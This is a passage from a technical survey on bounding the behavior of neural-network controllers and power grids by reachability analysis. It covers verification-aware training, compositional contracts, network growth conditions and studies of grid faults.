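This network has the same output as the earlier one at every x in that region. But −x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], and interval propagation gives the exact range, [0, 1]. Training can therefore make a controller easier to bound without changing its behavior, if the training objective rewards weights that suit the bounding method. Training can also change the behavior, for example by making the action vary less from state to state.

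### Training on sets of states

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method behind the second controller. It trains two networks together: the controller, and a critic that estimates how good each action is. In simplified form, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a state from the training runs and enclose it in a small box, which represents possible errors in measuring the state.
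2. Pass the box through the controller as a zonotope to bound its actions.
3. Adjust the controller's weights to improve the critic's estimate for the action at the center of the set, and to make the set narrower.

The third step penalizes the logarithm of the set's width. A variant also penalizes the width of the critic's output.

On the benchmarks they tested, Wendl and colleagues could verify these controllers for measurement errors up to nine times as large as with other training methods. One of those methods, adversarial training, searches for individual harmful errors and trains the controller to withstand them. The resulting controllers resisted the kind of attack they had trained against, but their guaranteed performance was no better than that of ordinary controllers. Unlike the computed set, which covers every error in the box, a search may miss the worst one.

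NNV, the tool absent from the 2026 competition, could not verify the ordinary navigation controller. It verified the one trained on sets, but took 1,903 seconds.

### Putting the reachable set in the objective

Training can also penalize the states that the closed loop might reach. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute the whole tube at every training update, using linear relaxation one step at a time. The objective rewards reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles, and includes a term for the total volume of the boxes in the tube:

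Σₜ Πᵢ (upper limit of state i at step t − lower limit of state i at step t)

The bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so the training program can calculate how each weight affects this volume and adjust that weight accordingly. On a two-state oscillator, training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that estimated these effects numerically.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained two controllers for a unicycle, one with a weight of 4 on the volume term and the other with a weight of 0.05. Their sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the computed tube was much tighter for the controller trained with the larger weight. This is close to the ideal case in the ReLU example, where the bound improves and the behavior stays the same.

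Another term in the objective favors tubes that stop growing. In one run, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the step-22 box afterward. A short computation thus gave a guarantee for all later time. The guarantee is rather loose, because the box was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the nearby goal region was 1 unit across.

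These terms are penalties, so a controller can finish training and still fail to meet the safety requirement, as Chaudhury et al. and Wendl et al. both point out. The analyst must still verify the finished controller.

Li and colleagues compare training on the verifier's own bounds with a common alternative, which finds states where the controller fails and adds them to the training data. For a quadrotor, training on the bounds produced a model that was five times faster to verify. When the state region is large, their method splits it during training and bounds each piece, because a single bound over the whole region could be too loose to train on.

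*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) applies a similar penalty, on the average squared width of the action intervals, to a larger controller with 17 inputs, 128 hidden units and 6 outputs. The controller drives a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. The method combines up to 20 control steps into one network and works backward from a target to find the starting states that lead there. The guarantee covers only a linearized version of the robot, not the simulator in which the controller was trained. Albool and Shoukry test the connection between the two by experiment. Wendl and colleagues note that current toolboxes do not support the complex simulators common in reinforcement learning, so controllers trained in them often have no sound bound on the full closed loop.

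### What a tighter bound costs

A penalty on the width of the action set can make a controller worse at steadying the grid, as with the invented battery. Ignoring its ±0.5 MW margin, the battery draws 40 MW per hertz of deviation, so its actions span ±8 MW when the frequency can be off by up to 0.2 Hz. Halving the response to 20 MW per hertz narrows this to ±4 MW. But each step then multiplies the deviation by 0.8 instead of 0.6, so after five steps an initial deviation of 0.2 Hz has fallen to 0.066 Hz instead of 0.016 Hz.

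A penalty on the width of future states has the opposite effect in this example, because a stronger response, up to 100 MW per hertz, shrinks the deviation faster. The choice of penalty therefore depends partly on whether the analyst needs a narrow range of actions or a narrow tube.

Wendl and colleagues observed a similar loss in a drone that moves only up and down. The controller trained with a penalty on its action set was the most robust to large measurement errors, but it brought the drone to its target height more slowly. When errors were small or absent, such controllers could do worse than ordinary ones. Shifting part of the penalty to the critic recovered some of the lost performance and kept much of the robustness.

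Training also takes longer. On the navigation task, ten training epochs took 2.4 seconds with the ordinary method, 4.4 seconds with a penalty on the actions alone, and 12.4 seconds when sets also passed through the critic. For small controllers, the extra training time is probably minor compared with the verification time saved.

Training a controller to be easier to bound need not hurt its performance much. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* adds a penalty on the tube's width to the usual tracking objective and gradually lengthens the horizon during training. In its tests on 1,000 random starting sets, this gave much tighter tubes with only slightly worse tracking.

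However, the benefit did not last over long horizons. In quadrotor tests extended to five times the original horizon, 42% of the tubes became infinitely wide. Splitting the starting range of the aircraft's three angles reduced this to 24%. Among the tubes that stayed finite, splitting cut the median volume from 18.6 to 6.2 times the sampled estimate.

### A small controller under a large planner

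Some networks are too large to bound, however they were trained. Generative planners, which propose a path from an image, a written instruction or a description of the task, often have millions of parameters. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* presents SaGe-MP, a method that keeps such a planner out of the closed loop by using a small neural controller to steer the vehicle along the proposed path. The analysis treats the path as a fixed list of targets, so the tool has to bound only the small controller and the vehicle.

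In most of the experiments, the tracking controller has two hidden layers of 8 neurons each. It receives the differences between the current state and the next several targets, and corrects them. Bounding 100 steps took about two minutes on average for a drone with 6 state variables moving in a vertical plane, and 36 minutes for one with 12 state variables moving in three dimensions. The bounds hold for every starting state in a chosen region and every disturbance within a stated limit.

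Larger tracking networks follow the path more accurately, which makes the true reachable set smaller. But their bounds are looser, so the computed set is larger and can be less useful as a guarantee. In one test, the bounds for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons grew without limit, although its simulated trajectories did not.

For the planar drone, the researchers compared how often plans were safe before certification:

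| Planner | Plans sampled | Safe when executed directly | Safe with the tracking controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Flow-matching model | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |

SaGe-MP then discards every plan whose computed tube touches an obstacle or misses the goal. Under the model's assumptions, the remaining plans are safe for every starting point in the starting region. When a vision-language model planned for a ground vehicle without this filter, 16% of 50 trials were safe. The certified safety rate of 100% with the filter comes from rejecting plans, not from a better planner.

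The cost is some loss of freedom for the planner. SaGe-MP stores certified plans in a library. When the planner proposes a new plan, the vehicle follows the closest one in the library instead, which may differ from what the planner intended. The mismatch shrinks as the library grows. If each plan drawn from the planner has probability p of being close enough to the new one, then

C ≥ ln(1/α) / p

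draws are enough to include a close match with probability at least 1 − α. The result assumes that there are no disturbances and that plans close to the new one can also pass certification. With p = 5% and α = 1%, the library needs 93 draws. At 36 minutes each, as for the 12-state drone, checking them one after another would take about 56 hours, although the checks can run in parallel.

Most of this work happens in advance. In a test with the planar drone, checking stored tubes against new obstacle positions took about 0.12 seconds. A similar approach could work for a grid battery that follows a schedule from a large planning network, since only the small tracking controller would need an envelope. But if the planner responded to a fault with a new schedule, the existing tube would not cover it, so the battery would have to follow a certified schedule from the library or wait for a new analysis.

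## How does the error grow across coupled components?

Analyzing a network as one large system quickly becomes impractical as components are added. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) reports computation times for a line of vehicles, each with three state variables and its own neural controller. Applying the Reach-SDP method to the whole line at once took 4 seconds for one vehicle, 75 seconds for two and more than 11 hours for five. Bounding each vehicle separately took 21 seconds for five vehicles.

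Power grids are far larger than this. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), describes analyzing such networks in one piece as intractable. The usual remedy is to divide the network into components and treat what each one receives from its neighbors as an unknown input within known limits.

### One component at a time

In the method of Gates and colleagues, the next state of component i depends on its own state xᵢ, its own action uᵢ and its neighbors' states xⱼ:

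xᵢ(t+1) = Aᵢᵢ·xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t) + Bᵢ·uᵢ(t)

The matrices Aᵢⱼ describe how strongly each neighbor affects the component. At each time step, the method does the following for every component:

1. Join the component's current box to its neighbors' boxes, making one larger box of inputs.
2. Bound the component's controller and its next state over this larger box.
3. Store the result as the component's next box.

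Each calculation involves only one component and its neighbors, however large the network is, and the calculations for different components can run in parallel. For the vehicles, this method gave the same bounds as analyzing the whole line together. This is probably because a box around the whole line is the vehicles' boxes side by side, so both approaches discard the same information after each step.

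### Contracts and circular reasoning

This procedure needs every component's current box before it can compute any of the next ones. An analyst may instead want to bound each component once, for the whole horizon or for all time. That is circular, because the bound on each component depends on the bounds on its neighbors, which in turn depend on the bound on that component.

A contract states that a component's outputs will stay within one set as long as its inputs stay within another. Suppose that two areas of a grid have these contracts, where y₁ and y₂ are limits on the size of their frequency deviations in hertz:

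- Area 1 stays within 0.1 + 0.5·y₂.
- Area 2 stays within 0.1 + 0.5·y₁.

If the analyst proposes a limit of 0.4 Hz for both areas, each can guarantee 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 Hz. This is below the proposed limit, so the contracts are compatible. A limit of 0.15 Hz fails because each area can then guarantee only 0.175 Hz.

Compatible contracts avoid circular reasoning because a deviation in one area takes time to affect the other. Both areas start within their limits. If both have stayed within them up to some time step, each contract guarantees that its area will also be within its limits at the next step. The same argument then applies to every later step. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Chen, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) uses this reasoning in its proof, where each guarantee lasts one time step longer than the assumption behind it.

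Once the analyst has a compatible set of limits, fixed-point iteration can tighten it. Putting 0.3 Hz back into the formulas gives 0.25 Hz, and repeating the step gives 0.225 Hz and then values closer and closer to 0.2 Hz, where the limits stop changing. Chen and colleagues proved that this always converges if a component's guarantee never gets tighter when its neighbors' limits get looser. Every intermediate set of limits is also compatible, so the analyst can stop at any point, as long as the starting states lie within the limits chosen.

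Under the small-gain theorem, two components have compatible limits if ν₁·ν₂ < 1, where ν₁ is the factor by which component 2's limit contributes to component 1's, and ν₂ is the factor in the other direction. In the example, the product is 0.25. If both factors were 1.2, each round of guarantees would be looser than the last, and no finite limit would work.

Finding a first set of compatible limits is harder when the components are nonlinear. Chen and colleagues write that, for systems with continuous states, engineers had relied on intuition and trial and error to do this. Their method samples how each component's guarantee depends on its neighbors' limits, then solves one optimization problem to choose compatible limits. The computation grows linearly with the size of the network if the network is sparse, meaning each component has few neighbors.

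In *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2022) avoid the central search. They represent the contracts as zonotopes of adjustable size and define a function that measures how far the contracts are from fitting together. The function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and the components can reduce it by solving their own small problems and exchanging information about which changes would help. The researchers tested the method on a linear system with tens of thousands of dimensions. However, they designed the controllers and the contracts together, which is easier than finding contracts for existing neural controllers.

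### A recurrence for the whole network

For a single system, the width recurrence was w(k+1) ≤ L·w(k) + e. A network needs one such inequality per component, with extra terms for the neighbors. Let wᵢ(k) be the excess width of component i's set after k steps. Then

wᵢ(k+1) ≤ Mᵢᵢ·wᵢ(k) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·wⱼ(k) + eᵢ

where the sum runs over the other components. The factor Mᵢᵢ is the component's own growth per step. The gain Mᵢⱼ is the width that component i gains for each unit of excess width in component j's set. The last term, eᵢ, covers the excess that the analysis adds afresh at each step. None of these numbers is negative, since a looser bound on a neighbor cannot tighten the bound on component i.

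Collecting the widths into a vector w and the factors into a matrix M gives

w(k+1) ≤ M·w(k) + e

Applying this k times gives

w(k) ≤ Mᵏ·w(0) + (I + M + M² + … + Mᵏ⁻¹)·e

where I is the identity matrix. Whether this bound settles or grows without limit depends on the spectral radius of M, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue and the factor by which repeated multiplication by M eventually grows or shrinks a vector. If the spectral radius is below 1, the bound settles at (I − M)⁻¹·e. If it is 1 or more and every component adds some excess at each step, the bound grows forever.

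The small-gain condition for two components is a special case. The matrix for the two grid areas has zeros on its diagonal and the factors ν₁ and ν₂ elsewhere, so its spectral radius is √(ν₁·ν₂).

Now take N identical units. Each has an own factor of 0.8 and a gain of 0.03 from every other unit, and each adds the same excess e at every step. By symmetry all the widths stay equal, so the network's growth factor is

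0.8 + 0.03·(N − 1)

Starting from zero excess, the bounds are:

| Units | Growth factor | Excess after 10 steps | Excess after 100 steps | Steady excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.5e | 5e | 5e |
| 5 | 0.92 | 7.1e | 12.5e | 12.5e |
| 7 | 0.98 | 9.1e | 43e | 50e |
| 8 | 1.01 | 10.5e | 170e | none |
| 20 | 1.37 | 60e | more than 10¹⁴e | none |

Each gain is small and a single unit is comfortably stable, but adding an eighth unit makes the bound diverge. Going from five units to seven already quadruples the steady value of the excess. Over ten steps, however, seven and eight units give almost the same result, so a short-horizon analysis may be useful even if the spectral radius is slightly above 1.

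### Few neighbors or many

In that example, every unit affects every other. If each unit instead has at most d neighbors, the growth factor is at most 0.8 + 0.03·d, however many units there are. In a ring, where each unit has two neighbors, the factor is 0.86 and the steady excess is 7.1e. With six neighbors the steady excess is 50e, and with seven the bound can diverge.

Chen and colleagues note that power grids are typically sparse, because a node usually connects to only a few others. This sparsity helps if components affect one another only through the lines between them. But a model with a single frequency for the whole grid links every battery to every other through that frequency, even if no line joins them directly.

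A spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee useful bounds for a long one-way chain, such as a line of vehicles that each follow the one ahead. No effect in such a chain returns to its source, so the spectral radius is the largest own factor, 0.8, whatever the gains. The excess at each position settles over time, but the settled value can still grow along the chain. With a gain of 0.03, it levels off at about 5.9e. With a gain of 0.3, it is 5e for the first vehicle, 12.5e for the second and about 570e for the tenth.

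### Lost correlation

Separate boxes also ignore how the components' actions are related. For example, two of the invented batteries each act within 0.5 MW of 40·Δf, so if both measure the same frequency, their actions differ by at most 1 MW. Separate boxes of ±8.5 MW allow one battery to charge at 8.5 MW while the other discharges at 8.5 MW, a difference of 17 MW.

How much this matters depends on the quantity being bounded. For the batteries' combined power, the boxes give ±17 MW, as do the two bands taken over the whole range of frequencies, because the batteries can reach their extremes together. But the flow on a line between the batteries might depend on the difference between their actions, and the boxes' bound on that difference is 17 times too wide.

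Lost correlation can also make the recurrence diverge for a stable network. Suppose that eight units have the same factors as before, but each unit's deviation now pushes the others in the opposite direction:

xᵢ(t+1) = 0.8·xᵢ(t) − 0.03·(sum of the other deviations)

If S is the sum of all eight deviations, this is the same as

xᵢ(t+1) = 0.83·xᵢ(t) − 0.03·S(t)

Adding the eight equations gives S(t+1) = 0.59·S(t). The total shrinks quickly, and once it is negligible, each deviation is multiplied by 0.83 at each step. The network is stable, and would stay stable with up to 60 units.

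The separate boxes still grow by 1% per step. If one unit is at the top of its box, w, and the other seven are at the bottom, −w, that unit's next deviation is 0.8w + 0.21w = 1.01w. That combination may be possible at the start. The eight units cannot all keep reaching such extremes at every step, but the separate boxes do not rule this out.

Adding S as a ninth variable with its own bound solves the problem here. If each step adds e to every unit's width and 8e to the total's, the total's width settles at 19.5e and each unit's at 9.3e. Jafarpour and colleagues used a similar method within a single system. For the TORA cart, they tracked the sum and difference of two state variables as extra variables, then used the bounds on these to tighten the original box.

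For a large network, the analyst has to choose which combinations to track, because fifty units have 1,225 pairwise differences even if each unit has only one state variable. A quantity that physically links the components, such as a shared frequency, is a natural first choice. The analyst can also treat tightly coupled components as one group and use separate boxes only between groups, but this requires larger calculations.

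### A platoon with 200 state variables

Jafarpour and colleagues tested how their methods scale using a platoon of up to 50 vehicles moving in a plane. Each vehicle has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The leader has a neural controller with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to avoid an obstacle. Every other vehicle uses a simple formula to follow the one ahead. The table gives the computing time, in seconds, needed to bound 1.5 seconds of motion.

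| Vehicles | States | Face method | Composition method | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | failed |

With 50 times as many states, the face method took 8 times as long, the composition method 73 times and POLAR 455 times. JuliaReach was the fastest tool for one vehicle, but it timed out or reached its step limit on the two largest platoons under every setting tried. POLAR and JuliaReach were tested on a slightly easier problem, without the small disturbances or the limit on acceleration.

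These methods analyze the whole platoon in a single run, but they remain fast because they store its possible states as a box, with two equations per state variable. They therefore lose correlations between vehicles, just as separate boxes do. The composition method again gave tighter sets than the face method.

The experiment is good evidence that the tools can analyze a 200-state system in a practical amount of time. It is weaker evidence about error, because the researchers did not report how the excess width changed with the number of vehicles. Only the leader has a neural controller, so the tools had to bound just one network with four inputs, regardless of the platoon's length.

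Gates and colleagues gave every vehicle its own network, but a much smaller one, with two hidden layers of 15 units. They plotted bounds for a platoon of nine vehicles over five steps of 0.1 seconds. In both experiments, each vehicle responds only to the one ahead, so neither tests the feedback between components that made the eight-unit example diverge. Gates and colleagues also analyzed a four-area power network in which areas influence each other, but only over three steps.

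### A condition that can fail as networks grow

Nejati, Soudjani and Zamani (2020), in *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Functions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, combine safety certificates for individual components into one for a whole network. Their small-gain condition compares how strongly each component returns to normal with how strongly the others disturb it, and requires the spectral radius of the resulting matrix to be below 1. They warn that this condition depends on network size and "can be violated as the number of subsystems grows".

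A large network can still meet the condition, but only if the individual influences are weak enough. Nejati and colleagues applied their method to 100 oscillators that each affect all the others. For 100 of the units in the earlier example, each gain would have to be below about 0.002, a fifteenth of the gain that allowed seven units.

*Compositional abstraction for networks of control systems* (Zamani and Arcak, 2016) gives the same warning and proposes a different test, based on dissipativity. The test tracks a quantity like energy, which components can store, lose and pass to one another. Unlike a small-gain test, which uses only the size of each influence, it also uses the sign, so a gain in one component can cancel a loss in another.

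A simple case shows the difference. Suppose that each component's state changes at the rate

ẋᵢ = −xᵢ + Σⱼ mᵢⱼ·xⱼ

and define the total energy as V = ½·Σᵢ xᵢ². Its rate of change is

V̇ = −Σᵢ xᵢ² + Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢⱼ·xᵢ·xⱼ

If every pair of components i and j has equal and opposite influences on each other, then mᵢⱼ = −mⱼᵢ and the terms in the double sum cancel in pairs. That leaves V̇ = −2V, so the energy decays at the same rate regardless of the number of components or the strength of their coupling. The small-gain test still fails for two components with a coupling strength of 2, because the product of the gains is 4.

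Zamani and Arcak's general condition is a matrix inequality that combines the components' energy balances with the pattern of connections. In an example they give, a network of linear systems, the condition does not limit the number of components or their gains. *Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (2019) uses a similar inequality and cites earlier work showing that this kind of inequality holds for any number of components in many physical networks, including some networks of power generators.

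An energy bound can be loose for any one component because it limits only the total. If 100 components each start within ±1, the sum of their squared states may be as large as 100, and the energy bound alone would allow one component to reach 10. The method also needs an energy function for each component with its controller in place, which may be difficult to find if the neural controller was not trained with this in mind.

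More recently, *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) jointly trains neural networks that control each agent and networks that certify it reaches its goal without entering an unsafe region. Each agent accounts for only a limited number of nearby agents. The method trains and verifies the networks on a small system, then reuses them in a larger one built from matching pieces, which avoids repeating the work for every new agent. The paper tests this in simulations of robot teams and vehicle platoons.

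The certificate for reaching the goal still depends on a condition much like the earlier one. A matrix of influences between agents must have nonnegative off-diagonal entries, and all its eigenvalues must have negative real parts. For the identical units, M − I meets this condition with seven units but not with eight. Limiting the number of neighbors makes the condition easier to satisfy as the network grows, but does not remove it. Reuse also depends on finding matching pieces, which is easier in a platoon of identical vehicles than in a power grid with many kinds of generators, batteries and loads.

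## What has been shown on power grids?

To predict how a neural controller would affect a cascade, an analysis has to link a bound on the learned controller, the dynamics of the grid, the coupling between many components, and the tripping of equipment during the cascade. Studies of power grids have covered different parts of this analysis. Most involve no neural network, but they show how large a grid the set computations can handle and how long the bounds stay useful.

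### Following a grid through a fault

Grid models contain two kinds of variables. Generator speeds and angles take time to change, while the voltages at the grid's nodes, or buses, settle almost at once to whatever the circuit equations require. With x for the slow variables, y for the voltages and u for inputs such as power commands, the model is

ẋ = f(x, y, u)

0 = g(x, y, u)

Earlier reachability studies of grids simplified these equations or handled only a few variables. *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets* (Althoff, 2014) keeps both equations. Over each short time interval, its method replaces them with linear ones and adds a bound on the linearization error. The error and the reachable set depend on each other, so the method starts with a trial bound on the error, computes the set, and checks that the error over that set stays within the bound.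 If it doesn't, the method enlarges the bound and tries again.

Althoff tested this on two standard grids, the IEEE 14-bus and 30-bus systems, with five and six generators respectively. Each generator has three slow variables (angle, speed and torque), so the grids have 15 and 18 slow variables. The voltages and their angles add another 27 and 59 variables. Each generator follows a fixed rule that raises its torque when its speed falls.

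After 0.1 seconds, the plant producing the most power drops off the grid, then comes back 0.03 seconds later. The starting set is small, with speeds within about ±0.016 Hz of normal and angles within about ±0.3 degrees. The computation runs until every reachable state is back inside the starting set, which proves that the grid recovers. That happens after 4.0 seconds of grid time for the 14-bus system and 4.4 seconds for the 30-bus system. The table gives the computing times in seconds.

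| Grid | Error bounded for the whole grid | Error bounded in 2 areas | Error bounded in 4 areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 1,536 | 853 | – |
| 30-bus | 5,002 | 2,025 | 1,428 |

Bounding the linearization error takes about 90% of the computing time, and the work grows with the fifth power of the number of variables. Althoff therefore divided the grid into areas for that calculation only and kept the states of the whole grid together in one zonotope. The resulting sets were barely wider than without the division, and the 30-bus case took 24 minutes instead of 83.

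Computing a separate reachable set for each area would save about as much time, but on the 14-bus system those sets grew explosively after 0.27 seconds. Separate sets do not preserve the correlations between areas, so they allowed combinations of border voltages that excite oscillations.

The method also fails when the grid is close to losing stability. From the center of the starting set, the 14-bus grid can recover from an outage of up to 0.323 seconds. With an outage of that length, some simulated trajectories from elsewhere in the set recover, while others settle into a different steady state. The computed set then grows without limit once the plant reconnects. An analyst can shorten the assumed outage until the proof succeeds, but users of a cascade model can't choose how severe its faults are, and they may need bounds most when the grid is close to losing stability.

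### One generator at a time

El-Guindy, Chen and Althoff, in *Compositional Transient Stability Analysis of Power Systems* (2017), split the grid much more finely, treating each generator as its own subsystem. For every time interval, their algorithm does the following:

1. Solve the network equations and guess a range for the voltage and angle at each generator's bus.
2. Compute each generator's next set separately, letting its bus take any value in the guessed range.
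3. Put the sets for all the generators into the network equations to find the range of voltages they can produce.
4. If these voltages lie within the guess, accept the sets. Otherwise, widen the guess and repeat.

This is a contract between the generators and the network, renewed at every interval. The researchers tested it on the loss of one transmission line, which reconnects after the fault clears. They again ran the computation until all states had returned to the starting set, and compared the computing times with those of an earlier method that analyzes the whole grid at once.

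| Test grid | Slow variables | Voltages and angles | One generator at a time | Whole grid together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generator, 2 buses | 2 | 4 | 9.8 s | 10.1 s |
| 2 generators, 3 buses | 4 | 8 | 24 s | 52 s |
| 3 generators, 9 buses | 6 | 35 | 51 s | 20 min |

The sets are wider than those from the whole-grid method because the guessed ranges include voltages and angles that could not occur together. El-Guindy and colleagues note that the extra width could cause a false alarm if a set crosses a voltage limit.

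A gap in step 3 may matter more. The published formula linearizes the network equations but, unlike Althoff's method, does not add a bound on the linearization error. The result therefore seems sound only if the guessed ranges are wide enough to cover that error too. The simulated trajectories all stayed inside the sets, but simulations cannot prove that every possible trajectory would.

*Control and Stability of Power Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Elguindy, 2017), a doctoral thesis, reports using a compositional algorithm to establish stability after faults for grids with more than 100 state variables. The thesis also designs generator controllers and verifies them together with the grid. These controllers are linear and adjust to operating conditions, but they are not neural networks.

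### Six seconds of a 39-bus grid

Batteries, solar farms and many wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, which respond much faster than generators. In *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation*, Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the 39-bus New England test grid with five generators and five inverters. Four of the inverters are grid-forming, meaning they set their own frequency and voltage, and the fifth is grid-following, meaning it synchronizes to the grid.

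The method gets its speed from a simplified model. It assumes constant voltages, small angle differences and lines without resistance, which makes the equations linear and leaves 22 state variables. A change of coordinates then separates the motions that oscillate from those that don't. The method bounds the non-oscillating ones with intervals and each oscillating pair with a disk, which avoids the wrapping effect. The radius of a disk after t seconds is

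ρ(t) = e^(αt)·r₁ + ((1 − e^(αt))/(−α))·r₂

where r₁ is the size of the starting set, r₂ the strength of the disturbances, and α the rate of decay, which is negative for a damped oscillation. Over time the radius tends to r₂/(−α), so it stays bounded however long the horizon. A weakly damped oscillation gets a large disk, though: reducing the damping rate from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the limit five times as large.

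If a load jumps once and then stays constant, the method can compute a second tube, because each possible size of jump has its own new equilibrium and the grid's distance from that equilibrium shrinks with time. Taking the overlap of the two tubes gives tighter bounds.

In the main test, loads at two buses jumped after 0.25 seconds, one by 180 to 220 MW and the other by 135 to 165 MW. Computing the tube for a six-second period took 0.096 seconds. Simulating 30 load changes from these ranges in a detailed electromagnetic model took 384 seconds, about 4,000 times as long. In a second test, the load changed at one bus and, 0.75 seconds later, at another. The tubes again agreed closely with the detailed simulations.

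The guarantee holds only for the simplified model. In a detailed simulation of the first test, the frequency at the grid-following inverter left the tube for about 0.1 seconds just after the loads changed. The simplified model leaves out the fast circuit that this inverter uses to track the grid's frequency. Such a short exit may be harmless for an operator watching the grid settle, but a battery controller that reacts to frequency within that time could receive an input outside the region for which its envelope holds.

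The inverters' power references are among the inputs the method can bound, so an analyst could in principle enter a neural controller's range of actions there. Like the range method, this would treat the controller as an adversary. The analyst also could not use the tighter second tube, which requires constant inputs, because the controller's action keeps changing.

### Controlling the grid by areas

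Wooding, Lavaei and Soudjani (2023), in *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System*, designed controllers with guarantees instead of analyzing existing ones. They divided the New England grid into three areas, each with three generators and nine state variables. Their design method divides the state space into cells and finds an action for each cell. With nine variables, this would take too much time and memory, so they replaced each area with a three-variable model and proved a limit on how much the model can differ from the original.

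For one area, the researchers considered a sudden loss of 100 MW. Without control, the frequency would fall by 0.69 Hz. The controller, which acts through a fleet of electric vehicles, had to keep the drop below 0.35 Hz. The proven difference between the full and reduced models was at most 0.102 Hz, so on the reduced model the controller had to keep the drop below

0.35 − 0.102 = 0.248 Hz

Any controller that achieves this also meets the original limit on the nine-variable model. Finding one took 77 minutes and 34 seconds on a high-performance computer. In a six-second simulation, the two models' frequencies never differed by more than 0.054 Hz, about half the proven limit on that difference. Reducing the model makes the design possible but uses up almost a third of the permitted frequency drop.

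Wooding and colleagues use contracts to join the areas. The power that flows between two areas depends on the difference between their frequencies. One version of the method assumes that all areas always have the same frequency, which removes the coupling. The other treats the neighbors' frequencies as a disturbance within known limits. Areas can swing against each other just after a fault, so the version with disturbances is probably the better starting point for studying cascades.

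The paper also translates the frequency rules of Great Britain's grid into formal logic. After a loss of up to 1,320 MW, the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. After a larger loss, it may fall as low as 49.2 Hz but must return to the normal range within 60 seconds. Checking that return could require a tube ten times as long as Ajeyemi and colleagues' six-second tube. Another rule requires batteries that provide a fast response service to respond within one second after the frequency leaves a narrow band around 50 Hz. A behavior envelope could help check whether a neural controller follows this rule.

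### Microgrids with scheduled trips

A microgrid is a small local grid with its own power sources. In *Reachable Dynamics of Networked Microgrids With Large Disturbances*, Zhou, Zhang and Yue (2020) analyzed four connected microgrids with 5 sources, 28 loads and 32 branches. The model has 98 state variables because it includes the currents in the lines and loads as well as the sources. The power available from each source is uncertain by 20%.

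The method lets the grid's equations change during the run. At each event, the tool converts the current reachable set into a starting set for the changed grid, then continues with the new equations. The researchers tested three events:

- 30% of the load disconnects and stays off.
- A short circuit lasts for 0.1 seconds.
- A source trips and reconnects half a second later.

In each case the sets enclosed all the simulated trajectories and stayed close to them. Computing the sets for one second of motion took less time than running 30 simulations.

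The results depended heavily on the form of the equations and the type of set used. In tests on a single microgrid, a version that kept the circuit equations separate, as Althoff's does, began to diverge about half a second after 30% of the load tripped. Substituting the circuit equations into the others first avoided this. Ordinary zonotopes also failed on that event, so Zhou and colleagues used the overlap of several zonotopes, which can fit less symmetrical sets.

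The analyst chooses the time of every trip in this study in advance. The model leaves out protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a fault or overload occurs, so one failure cannot cause another. Zhou and colleagues name relays as future work.

### Learning the part of the grid that has no model

An analyst may lack equations for part of the grid, for example because its owner keeps them private. Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids*, replaced one of four microgrids with a neural differential equation, a neural network whose output is the rate at which the state changes. Training integrates this output over time and adjusts the weights until the resulting trajectory matches recorded measurements. The learned model predicts the currents the microgrid sends to its neighbors and, in some tests, the microgrid's control signals.

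A reachable set computed from the learned model bounds the model's behavior, not that of the actual microgrid. Zhou and Zhang therefore widen the set until it conforms to the measurements, which means that it contains every measured state. They do this by adding an interval E to the rates of change, which stands for the model's error:

1. Take a recorded trajectory, with its starting state and the disturbances that acted on it.
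2. Compute the model's reachable set from that start under those disturbances, with E added throughout.
3. Find an E that encloses every recorded state while widening the sets as little as possible.
4. Repeat this for the other recordings, then combine the results into one interval that covers them all.

Zhou and Zhang enclose the sets in boxes, which turns step 3 into a linear program.

A discrete-time example shows how this works. Suppose that a learned model multiplies the frequency deviation by 0.6 at each step. From 0.2 Hz it predicts 0.12, 0.072 and 0.043 Hz, but the measured values are 0.125, 0.070 and 0.045 Hz. If each step adds an error between a and b, the sets are:

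- [0.12 + a, 0.12 + b] after one step
- [0.072 + 1.6a, 0.072 + 1.6b] after two steps
- [0.0432 + 1.96a, 0.0432 + 1.96b] after three steps

The measurement after one step requires b to be at least 0.005, and the one after two steps requires a to be at most −0.00125. The interval [−0.00125, 0.005] also covers the third measurement, so it is the smallest interval that conforms to the measurements.

But if another recording went from 0.2 to 0.13 Hz in one step, it would fall outside the set, and b would have to double. Conformance guarantees only that the sets contain the recorded trajectories. The sets are sound for the actual microgrid only if the recordings include the largest errors the model can make. The same difficulty arises when sampling a controller's actions.

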